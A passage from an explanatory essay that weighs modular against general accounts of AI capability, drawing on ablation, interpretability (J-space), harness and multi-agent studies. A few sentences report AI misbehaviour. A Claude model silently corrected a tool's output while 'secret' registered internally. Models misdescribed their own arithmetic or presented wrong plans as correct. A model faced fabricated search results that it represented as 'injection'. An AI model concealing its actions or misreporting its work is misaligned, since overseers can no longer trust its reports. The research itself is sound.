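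Michael Hanna and colleagues object to this in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). If a neuron's activation normally stays near 40, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never received in training, and the whole model may malfunction. AlKhamissi and colleagues might therefore have found neurons with unusually large activations rather than a language network. Removing random neurons isn't a sufficient control, because most of them have ordinary activations.

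More careful methods replace a neuron's activation with its average, or with its value on a similar input. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested both removing units and replacing their activations with averages. Removing the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical rule lowered performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. This modest drop suggests that even a grammatical rule doesn't depend entirely on a small group of units.

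Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of separability, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these four abilities because different brain networks support them in people.

They wrote the problems in pairs that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each neuron then received a score:

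score = (activation on first version − activation on second version) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's activation would affect the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron with activations of 2 and 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.6. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the other version of the problem and tested the model on all the other tasks.

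| Neurons removed | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with damaged language neurons made grammatical mistakes but still reasoned well, while models with damaged physical neurons wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This contradicts Agüera y Arcas's claim that language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in language models. Damaging the social neurons harmed social reasoning more than formal reasoning, which is mild evidence against Ruthenis's view that deception and engineering are one ability. But answering short questions about people's feelings is very different from deceiving them.

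In GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks, so the divisions in the stronger models probably reflect how they reason and not merely what the questions are about. Nobody designed these divisions, and Han and colleagues suggest they develop because separate neurons let a model learn about one subject without damaging what it has learned about another.

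The neurons for different kinds of task still overlapped. Two tasks of the same kind had 12.9% of their combined neurons in common, and two tasks of different kinds had 3.0%. If each task has a set of 1,000 neurons, two tasks of the same kind share about 229 and two tasks of different kinds share about 58. Two random sets of that size, each containing 0.1% of all neurons, would share about one. The 58 could belong to a process that all reasoning uses, or they could affect nearly everything the model does.

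The method is also likely to miss a general process. It scores each neuron by the difference in its activations between two versions of a problem, so a neuron that is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, however important it is. If a core process runs the same way on both versions of every problem, Han and colleagues would not select or remove its neurons. Their results are therefore good evidence that the models have separable parts, but do little to rule out a general process as well.

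AlKhamissi and colleagues also built a model with deliberate divisions, called a Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners. They divided the layers of an existing language model into four "experts", for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and trained each to specialise. Removing an expert substantially lowered scores on tests in its subject. With all four experts, the model did about as well as comparable ordinary models, or better, so clear divisions need not make a model less capable. But the experts all began as parts of one trained network, so this is not evidence that engineers could build them separately and join them later.

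### A planned rhyme and an injected thought

None of the studies so far removed planning or self-modelling. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities by finding a piece of information inside a model and changing it.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a simple form of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They asked it to continue a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and it then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they added a representation of "green", the line ended in "green".

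The changes affected the whole line, so the model was choosing earlier words to suit the last one. This counts as planning because the model used a future result to decide what to do first. But the experiment replaced one plan with another and did not remove the ability to plan, so it can't show whether planning has its own mechanism, or whether the same mechanism would help a model organise a house move.

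The same researchers found a mechanism for one kind of self-modelling, knowing what one knows. By default, the model tended to say that it couldn't answer a question. Representations of familiar names suppressed this response. When the researchers activated these representations for an unfamiliar name, the model invented an answer.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report on their own internal states. He told a model that he might inject a "thought" into its network. On some trials he then added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said immediately that it had detected an injected thought, and named the concept. The timing matters because if the model had first written something odd, it could have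 detected the change by reading its own words.

With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a model that says "yes" at random on 20% of all trials will also detect about 20% of injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers tell the model beforehand that half the trials are controls, and they score detecting a thought separately from naming it.

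Lindsey warns that models may embellish their reports. Opus 4.1 called the injected thought "overly intense", but the prompt may have suggested this description. Models can also be wrong about how they work. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by estimating the total along one path and calculating the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. So models have at least some access to their own states, but this access is unreliable and doesn't extend to everything they do.

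### A shared workspace

Planning and introspection may depend on the same internal resource. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched several of Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They tested whether these concepts behave like the contents of the global workspace that Baars proposed for the brain.

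At each token, a model has a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer uses and updates. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to *h* at one layer affects the final layer, at that token and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a table of effects for each layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Multiplying *h* by *J* and then applying the step that normally turns the model's final numbers into words gives a score for every token. A high score for "spider" means the model is in a state that tends to lead to the word "spider" sooner or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they call the set of states it picks out the J-space.

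For one of their prompts, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, these swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

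The J-space makes up a small part of a model's internal activity. In another set of 90 questions, it contained about 10 to 15% of the variation in the pattern for the missing concept. Swapping this part changed the answer on 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so on 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

Different processes can use the same contents. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers tried such swaps with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers, so the J-space may not carry every kind of content.

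A language model can rely on an internal representation for some tasks and not for others. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while a model was reading a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks while suppressing the ten most active J-space concepts at every token, except for words the model was about to produce.

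- **Little affected:** multiple-choice exams, judging whether a text is positive or negative, judging grammar, finding an answer in a passage, and picking the odd one out.
- **Badly affected:** questions that need an unstated intermediate step, analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, and writing sonnets.

Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on the second group. Sonnet did better on math word problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps held information that would otherwise have been in the J-space.

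This pattern doesn't quite fit either the assembly or the threshold column in the table of predictions, because many dissimilar abilities failed together but many others survived. It more closely resembles the effect of damage to the multiple-demand network in people. It is also a problem for breadth scores. The exam in the first group was MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, so a model could keep a high score on a broad test after losing much of its ability to combine information.

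The J-space was also involved in planning and introspection. When Sonnet 4.5 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed that it had planned to end the second with "fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned word had also affected the word before it. In a version of the injected-thought test, the model reported the injected concept on 54% of trials. This fell to 9% when the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that best relay J-space contents. Switching off random heads had no such effect. In ordinary text, switching off the J-space heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

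There are also hints that models monitor themselves. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think of something while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. The word "damn" also appeared there on 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model's final stages of training. The model could be reacting to its failure, but they point out that the instruction itself might have caused the word to appear.

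Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the workspace theory for the brain, welcomed the results. But their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons, whereas the J-space is a set of patterns spread over neurons that also carry other information.

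Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, were less sure that the J-space is one thing. The lens selects patterns that influence what a model says, so it is not very surprising that they influence a lot else. Some might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through unrelated mechanisms. A limited capacity would suggest a single workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues found that only about six unrelated words from a list were present at a time. But the lens can find only single-token concepts, so the real workspace may hold more. Butlin and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of specialised modules for a workspace to connect.

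Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, found the evidence for a shared working memory convincing. His team reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, though some effects were weak. They failed to reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or because they made a mistake. On questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step. A pattern for "France" may already be close to the one for "Paris", so changing the country could change the capital without any reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues had tested this in Claude and found that swapping the step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as would be expected if the model works out the step first.

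Nanda also notes that the lens mostly shows what information a model is using, not how the model calculates it. The J-space is therefore not the universal planning process that Ruthenis predicts, although such a process might use it. For now, it is better evidence for integration, because it shows that a network can develop a common format that lets many processes share results without engineers designing the connections.

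Neither Han and colleagues' 46 tasks nor the fourteen in the J-space experiment include tool use. Other tests offer only hints. When a Claude model received fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake" and "injection". When another silently corrected a tool's wrong output, the lens showed "secret" immediately after that output. So information from tools seems to enter the same space as everything else, but this doesn't tell us whether the decision to use a tool has its own mechanism. Researchers could test that by removing the neurons that matter most when a model decides to call a calculator, then checking whether it still calls a search engine and still does mental arithmetic.

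### When removal misleads

Removing a part can make it look unimportant when another part does the same job. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this problem in a small language model. Removing single units that signal whether a word is a grammatical function word had almost no effect on the model's predictions, because many units carried the same signal. The paper proposes removing the signal from all of them at once.

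Networks can also compensate during the test itself. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. A small drop after removal therefore sets only a lower limit on how much the part normally contributes.

Overlap causes the opposite mistake. One neuron can take part in many unrelated processes, so removing it may damage two abilities that have nothing else in common. The researcher would then wrongly infer that the abilities share a mechanism. Swapping one concept for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did, reduces this problem because it leaves most of the neuron's other functions intact. But Nanda warns that the lens finds each concept only approximately, so a swap may leave some of the old concept behind and disturb others.

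Brains compensate for lost tissue over years instead of milliseconds. Han and colleagues note that some children who lose an entire hemisphere to epilepsy surgery grow up with close to normal abilities. An adult who lost the same tissue would be severely disabled. The surgery therefore shows what a developing brain can do without, which is different from what an adult brain uses. Researchers can restore what they removed from a network and try another combination, but a model with two million neurons has about two trillion pairs to test.

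## Tests of systems assembled from a model and added parts

A harness is much easier to take apart than a brain or a neural network, because engineers put every part there and can switch any of them off. *From chat to act*, an article for doctors about AI agents, divides an agent into a model, its tools, and an orchestration layer that handles memory and planning. Many harnesses also include a checker. The added parts do roughly these jobs:

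- **Memory** stores earlier work and puts it back in front of the model.
- **Tools** do things the model can't do alone, such as searching the web or running code.
- **A planning loop** calls the model repeatedly, once for each step or subgoal.
- **A checker** tests the model's output and sends back any errors it finds.

Ablation, or removing one of these parts, is the most direct test of assembly. The model's parameters stay the same, so a consistent drop in performance must come from the missing part or from what the model did with it. Researchers also don't have to find the part first, as they do when they ablate neurons. But they have to try the same part with several models to separate the part's contribution from the model's, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

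### A planner made from six copies of GPT-4

When language models in 2023 planned a route through a building described in words, they often moved between rooms that weren't connected, yet they could recognise the same move as impossible if asked about it separately. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) concluded in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* that the models could often do the separate jobs involved in planning but couldn't coordinate them. The researchers built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) to coordinate these jobs. *Nature Communications* published a version of the study in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

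MAP has six modules, each a copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and at most three worked examples. Most of the modules have a rough counterpart in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people rely on for planning.

| Module | Job | Brain area with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Suggests two possible moves | None named |
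| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the position after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

One of the tests was a disguised version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The disguised version has three lists, A, B and C. A number can move only from the right-hand end of one list to the right-hand end of another, and only if it is larger than every number already there. Suppose A holds 0, 1 and 2, the other lists are empty, and the goal is to get all three numbers into C in order. If every module does its job, MAP solves the puzzle like this:

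1. The TaskDecomposer works out that 0 has to reach C first and that 1 and 2 are in its way. It sets a subgoal with 0 in A, 1 and 2 in B, and nothing in C.
2. The Actor suggests moving 2 to B or moving 2 to C.
3. The Monitor approves both. It would have rejected moving 1, because 2 is to the right of it.
4. The Predictor works out the two resulting positions, and the planner repeats the process from each to look two moves ahead.
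5. The Evaluator estimates the distance to the subgoal. Moving 2 to B is tempting, since 2 has to end up there, but then 1 can't join it. From that position the subgoal is three moves away. With 2 in C, it is only two moves away, so the planner moves 2 to C.
6. The Orchestrator finds that the position doesn't match the subgoal yet, so the loop continues. Two moves later it does match, and the planner turns to the final goal, which takes four more moves.

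The solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible. The table shows how often GPT-4 and MAP solved puzzles with three numbers, and the effect of removing parts of MAP.

| System | Puzzles solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| Full MAP | 74% | 0% |
| MAP without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| MAP without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
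| MAP without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

The three removals lowered the score by 24, 42 and 47 percentage points, which add up to 113. But MAP beats plain GPT-4 by only 63 points, so the parts' contributions can't simply add. They come closer to multiplying. The three removals left 68%, 43% and 36% of the full score. If the contributions multiplied exactly, a planner with none of the three parts would keep about 11% of the full score. It would then solve about 8% of the puzzles, which is close to the 11% that plain GPT-4 solves. Nobody ran that test, and there were only 24 puzzles, so the match could be partly luck.

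A model with only some of the modules can also do worse than the model alone. With either the Monitor or look-ahead removed, MAP did worse than a single copy of GPT-4 that had seen two examples. Someone who tested only those versions might have concluded that modules don't help.

The researchers did part of the integration themselves, by writing a known strategy for the puzzle into the TaskDecomposer's instructions and choosing which modules to use for each kind of task. They left out the TaskDecomposer for finding routes, the look-ahead step for a set of harder planning problems, and the Evaluator and Orchestrator for general-knowledge questions. The strategy alone doesn't explain MAP's success, since it raised plain GPT-4's score only from 11% to 23% and made no difference to GPT-4 with examples. But MAP isn't yet a general planner, because it needs people to choose its modules for every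 new kind of task.

Mondal and colleagues also examined six puzzles that MAP failed to solve in one run. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes. The Actor and Evaluator made mistakes in all six, by failing to suggest or choose a useful move. So GPT-4 could apply rules reliably when that was its only job, but was worse at judging which moves were promising.

Every module in MAP is the same model, so MAP is better evidence about integration than about separate mechanisms. It made GPT-4 use only abilities it already had, but in a sensible order. This took about 43 calls to the model for each puzzle. MAP also helped a smaller model, Llama3-70B, which solved 50% of the puzzles with MAP and at most 29% without it.

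### An outside program that checks the plan

MAP's Monitor is a language model, so it could be wrong about the rules. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposed using ordinary software instead. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that language models can't plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans. In this design, the model writes a plan and a separate program checks it against a formal description of the task. If the plan fails, the program reports the errors and the model tries again. The system may never find a plan, but it won't output one that breaks the rules.

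The proposal came with little experimental support. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) then reported notable gains on scheduling tasks for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kambhampati's group ran a more informative test when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave both models the same verifiers.

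| Task | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with verifier | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (at least 20 moves) | 23.7% | 98.2% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes round a grid) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Colouring a network | 64% | 94% | 50% | 84% |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% | 1.7% | 41.1% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 1% | 3.5% |

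Some of the improvement comes from having more attempts. A model that succeeds 24% of the time would solve 85% of problems within seven independent attempts. Seven real attempts would solve fewer, because a model that fails a hard problem once will probably fail it again. o1-preview reached 98% on the blocks problems within seven rounds, so the verifier's feedback probably helped too.

The Sokoban results best separate the effect of the added part from that of the model. Without the verifier, the two models solved almost the same number of the 55 puzzles, seven and six. With it, o1-preview solved 24 and o1-mini solved seven. The researchers gave o1-mini fewer rounds, but only because its score had stopped improving. So the same part can help one model a lot and barely help another that scores about the same without it.

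A threshold theorist would expect this if only o1-preview had the general ability to use added parts. But o1-mini gained 34 points on colouring networks, slightly more than o1-preview did, and 39 points on travel itineraries. Because o1-mini could use feedback for some tasks but not others, the results fit an ability that comes in degrees better than an all-or-nothing one.

Reasoning models have since made the original claim out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning problems of eight kinds and gave them to models without tools and to classical planners, which are specialised programs that search systematically for a sequence of actions. The results include a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 of the problems, while the best classical planner solved 234. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5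 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

The models didn't rely only on familiar words. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the problems with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152. Several correct plans ran to more than 200 steps, which leaves little room for uncorrected mistakes.

These results weaken the claim that a verifier is what makes planning possible, but they don't weaken the case for using one to guarantee that a plan is correct. A language model can still present a wrong plan as correct, and Corrêa and colleagues used a verification program to catch such plans. Classical planners also use far less computing power and are better at some kinds of problem. On a set of 45 problems about planetary rovers, the best classical planner solved 34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. However, a verifier is available only where someone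 can write the rules down, so no program can check whether a wedding seating plan will keep both families happy.

### Two scores for the same model

The games in ARC-AGI-3 advance only when the player acts, and the player must work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation set the human standard for efficiency by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions that successful players took on each level.

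ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward any notes the model writes but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read. When a conversation gets long, it also uses "compaction", which replaces the older parts with a shorter version.

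ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the difference is 36 points. More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that Astra did much better on the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than on the Standard harness with as much reasoning as possible, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. A model on that setting presumably has little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction may account for much of its gain. The adapter changed both features at once, so these scores can't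 show how much each contributed.

On the assembly view, memory is the added part that completed the system. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs also used about half as many tokens and were 3.66 times as fast, probably because, with memory, the model didn't have to work out the game again before each move.

OpenAI had already defended a different interpretation in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company trains and releases its models with their private reasoning kept. The official harness discarded this reasoning, and it also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. If OpenAI is right, the Standard harness shows the model after an ablation, not before a part was added.

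Both interpretations are compatible with the scores because they differ on what counts as the starting point. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games, and everything in its memory came from the game or from Astra. But Astra can't do the same things without that memory. The ability belongs to Astra and the adapter together, and it depends on training that taught the model to use its own earlier reasoning.

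Comparing Astra with Sol gives a rough idea of how much the model matters. On the public games, OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. At maximum effort on a private set, the adapter raised Astra's from 62.7% to 98.6%. Which model memory helped more depends on the calculation. The score of Sol, the weaker model, nearly tripled while Astra's rose by just over half, but Astra closed 96% of the gap to full marks and Sol only 29%. The games were also different, and OpenAI ran Sol's test itself.

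ARC Prize found that once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on the games they solved. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Understanding therefore seems to be a small threshold within each game. This may explain why memory matters so much here, since a model has to compare many moves to understand a game, which is difficult if the harness discards what it concluded from them.

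A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. Drexler's scheme includes a service that develops other services, and this is a small version of it. Engineers supplied a general part, a place to run code, and the model built the specialised parts. On the assembly view, these programs are still added parts, but people no longer have to decide what they should be.

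### When more agents make things worse

Instead of adding a memory or a checker, engineers can add whole agents. In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model take different roles, such as programmer, tester and manager, and send each other messages. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues studied why these systems fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven popular systems and identified 14 types of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of three broader groups, based on a little over 200 records:

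- Poor specification, such as unclear instructions or roles, accounted for 42% of failures.
- Misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's message, accounted for 37%.
- Poor checking of the results accounted for 21%.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix poor specification in an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' work. The researchers didn't expect better models to be enough either. They compared the systems to organisations, which can fail badly even when everyone in them is capable.

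The percentages show how the failures divide up, but not how many of the same tasks a single model would have failed. A single model can also misread instructions or fail to check its work. The misalignment group is the best evidence that combining agents causes failures of its own, because an agent working alone has no other agent to ignore.

Some failures come from simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system that begins by prompting a model to recruit a team of agents and list them in a set format. With a fairly small model, more than half the errors on both competition mathematics and a broad academic exam occurred because the model's responses were in the wrong format, so the system failed before producing an answer. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and stricter software could prevent some of them.

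Other failures happen even when messages get through. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents had to estimate probabilities. In one, a minority of agents had the right view but gave it up after the rest criticized it. In the other, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes further failures that arise when each agent has private information, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability the task needs.

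To measure how much coordination hurts performance, researchers have to compare teams with a single agent under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues did this for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with agents that worked independently, agents with a coordinator, agents that talked to each other directly, and a mixture of the last two. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and amount of computation, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

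Whether a team of agents outperformed a single agent depended on the task. A team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can investigate separate questions at the same time. Every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before.

Simon's idea of near-decomposability predicts this pattern. Financial analysis splits into largely independent parts, so a summary from each agent is enough. The steps of a long plan depend on each other, and each handover between agents can lose information that a later step requires. When total computing power is fixed, messages between agents also use some that a single agent could have applied to the problem.

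Even on suitable tasks, teams of agents become less efficient beyond a certain size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, when agents built web applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with larger teams. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, but one would expect it to rise if agents in larger teams have to exchange more information to coordinate.

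So the objection that components may not integrate cleanly is correct for many of these systems. But the same models worked well together on one task and badly on another, so how well they integrate depends partly on the task. Most of these systems also connect agents through written messages and prompts, and the models had little or no training in working as a team.

### The bitter lesson and learned tool use

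In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems. He said this helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually do better. He gave examples from chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon built both Hearsay-II, which had separate programs and a shared blackboard, and Harpy for the same speech-recognition project. Harpy combined sounds, words and grammar in a single large network and searched it, and it did better than Hearsay-II.

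MAP, too, seems to have been surpassed by a model without added modules. On a set of problems about delivering goods by truck and aeroplane, GPT-4 solved 7% alone and 24% with MAP's modules. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 94% of problems of this type with no modules. On block puzzles with misleading names, MAP scored 27% and o1-preview scored 53%. These aren't controlled comparisons, since o1-preview is a different model and the problems may not have been identical. But reinforcement learning apparently gave o1-preview much of the coordination that MAP's designers specified by hand.

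The outside verifier still helped o1-preview a great deal, and better memory helped Astra. The parts that became unnecessary were mostly roles the model was playing anyway, while those that stayed useful supply something the network can't easily provide, such as an exact check, a lasting record or up-to-date information. This is a reason to expect hand-written instructions to lose their value sooner than tools. It also fits Brockman's remark that some of OpenAI's carefully written skills now make Astra worse.

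A tool can remain separate from a model while the model learns how to use it. Early harnesses typically put a description of the tool and instructions for when to use it in the prompt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3, released in April 2025, when and how to use tools. During training, the model can call a tool at any point in a task, and the result goes into its context before it continues. Rewards for good final answers therefore also reinforce its decisions about what to search for and when to stop, so developers don't have to write a rule for each decision.

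Results on OpenAI's BrowseComp test, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, suggest that web access helps a model much more when it has been trained to browse. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without web access and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, which OpenAI built on a version of o3 and trained to browse, scored 51.5%. Part of the gap comes from a better underlying model, and OpenAI acknowledged that Deep Research's training included data aimed at this kind of question.

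Learned integration supports the claim that parts can be separate, but counts against the claim that ordinary engineering is enough to join them. A search engine is still a separate part, and its owners can improve it without retraining the model. But training on whole tasks taught the network what to search for, when to search and whether to rely on the results. Assembly theorists can accept this if they count training as a way of building connections, as LeCun does, but they then have to give up the idea that an engineer can finish each ability separately and plug it in.

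A threshold theorist could say that skill at using tools is itself the general ability. That would be more convincing if models could use an unfamiliar tool about as well as one they had practised with. The programs Astra wrote for the maze game hint that they can, but developers train models heavily to write code, so these tools may have been more familiar to Astra than the game was.

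## The record of frontier systems up to late 2026

If general capability comes from crossing a threshold, many different abilities should improve within a short period. Frontier models (the most capable at any given time) now have a long enough history to look for such a period. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, covers most of that history.

| Model | Release | Index |
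|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |

The last figure comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. The top five models came from three companies and were within three points of each other. The gap might be wider if one company had crossed a threshold that its rivals hadn't.

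In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So the pace increased once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

Small differences in pace mean little, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results arrive. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166, three points lower than in October. After GPT-5, the best score rose by about 15 points a year using the lower figure, or about 18 using the higher one.

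The models of November 2026 don't seem to break the pattern either. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

### Whether reasoning explains the speed-up

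The most obvious explanation for the change in 2024 is that models began reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. This was five months after Epoch AI's date for the change, but a line fitted to scattered points is too imprecise to identify the exact month.

If reasoning were a finished part that developers added to their models, the index should have risen once and then returned to its old pace. There may have been a small one-time rise, since the index gained 12 points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which would take nearly ten months at 15 points a year. But the index kept rising faster than its old pace of eight points a year.

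So if reasoning is the cause, either it kept improving or it made other kinds of training more productive. An assembly theorist would expect continued improvement from a widely used component that developers keep working on. The second explanation is closer to the threshold position, which holds that one property makes other abilities easier to gain. The index can't distinguish between the two, and companies were also spending more on computing power and training data in the same period. A fairer test would give one copy of a pretrained network reasoning training and another copy the same amount of ordinary training, then compare how quickly each learned new subjects.

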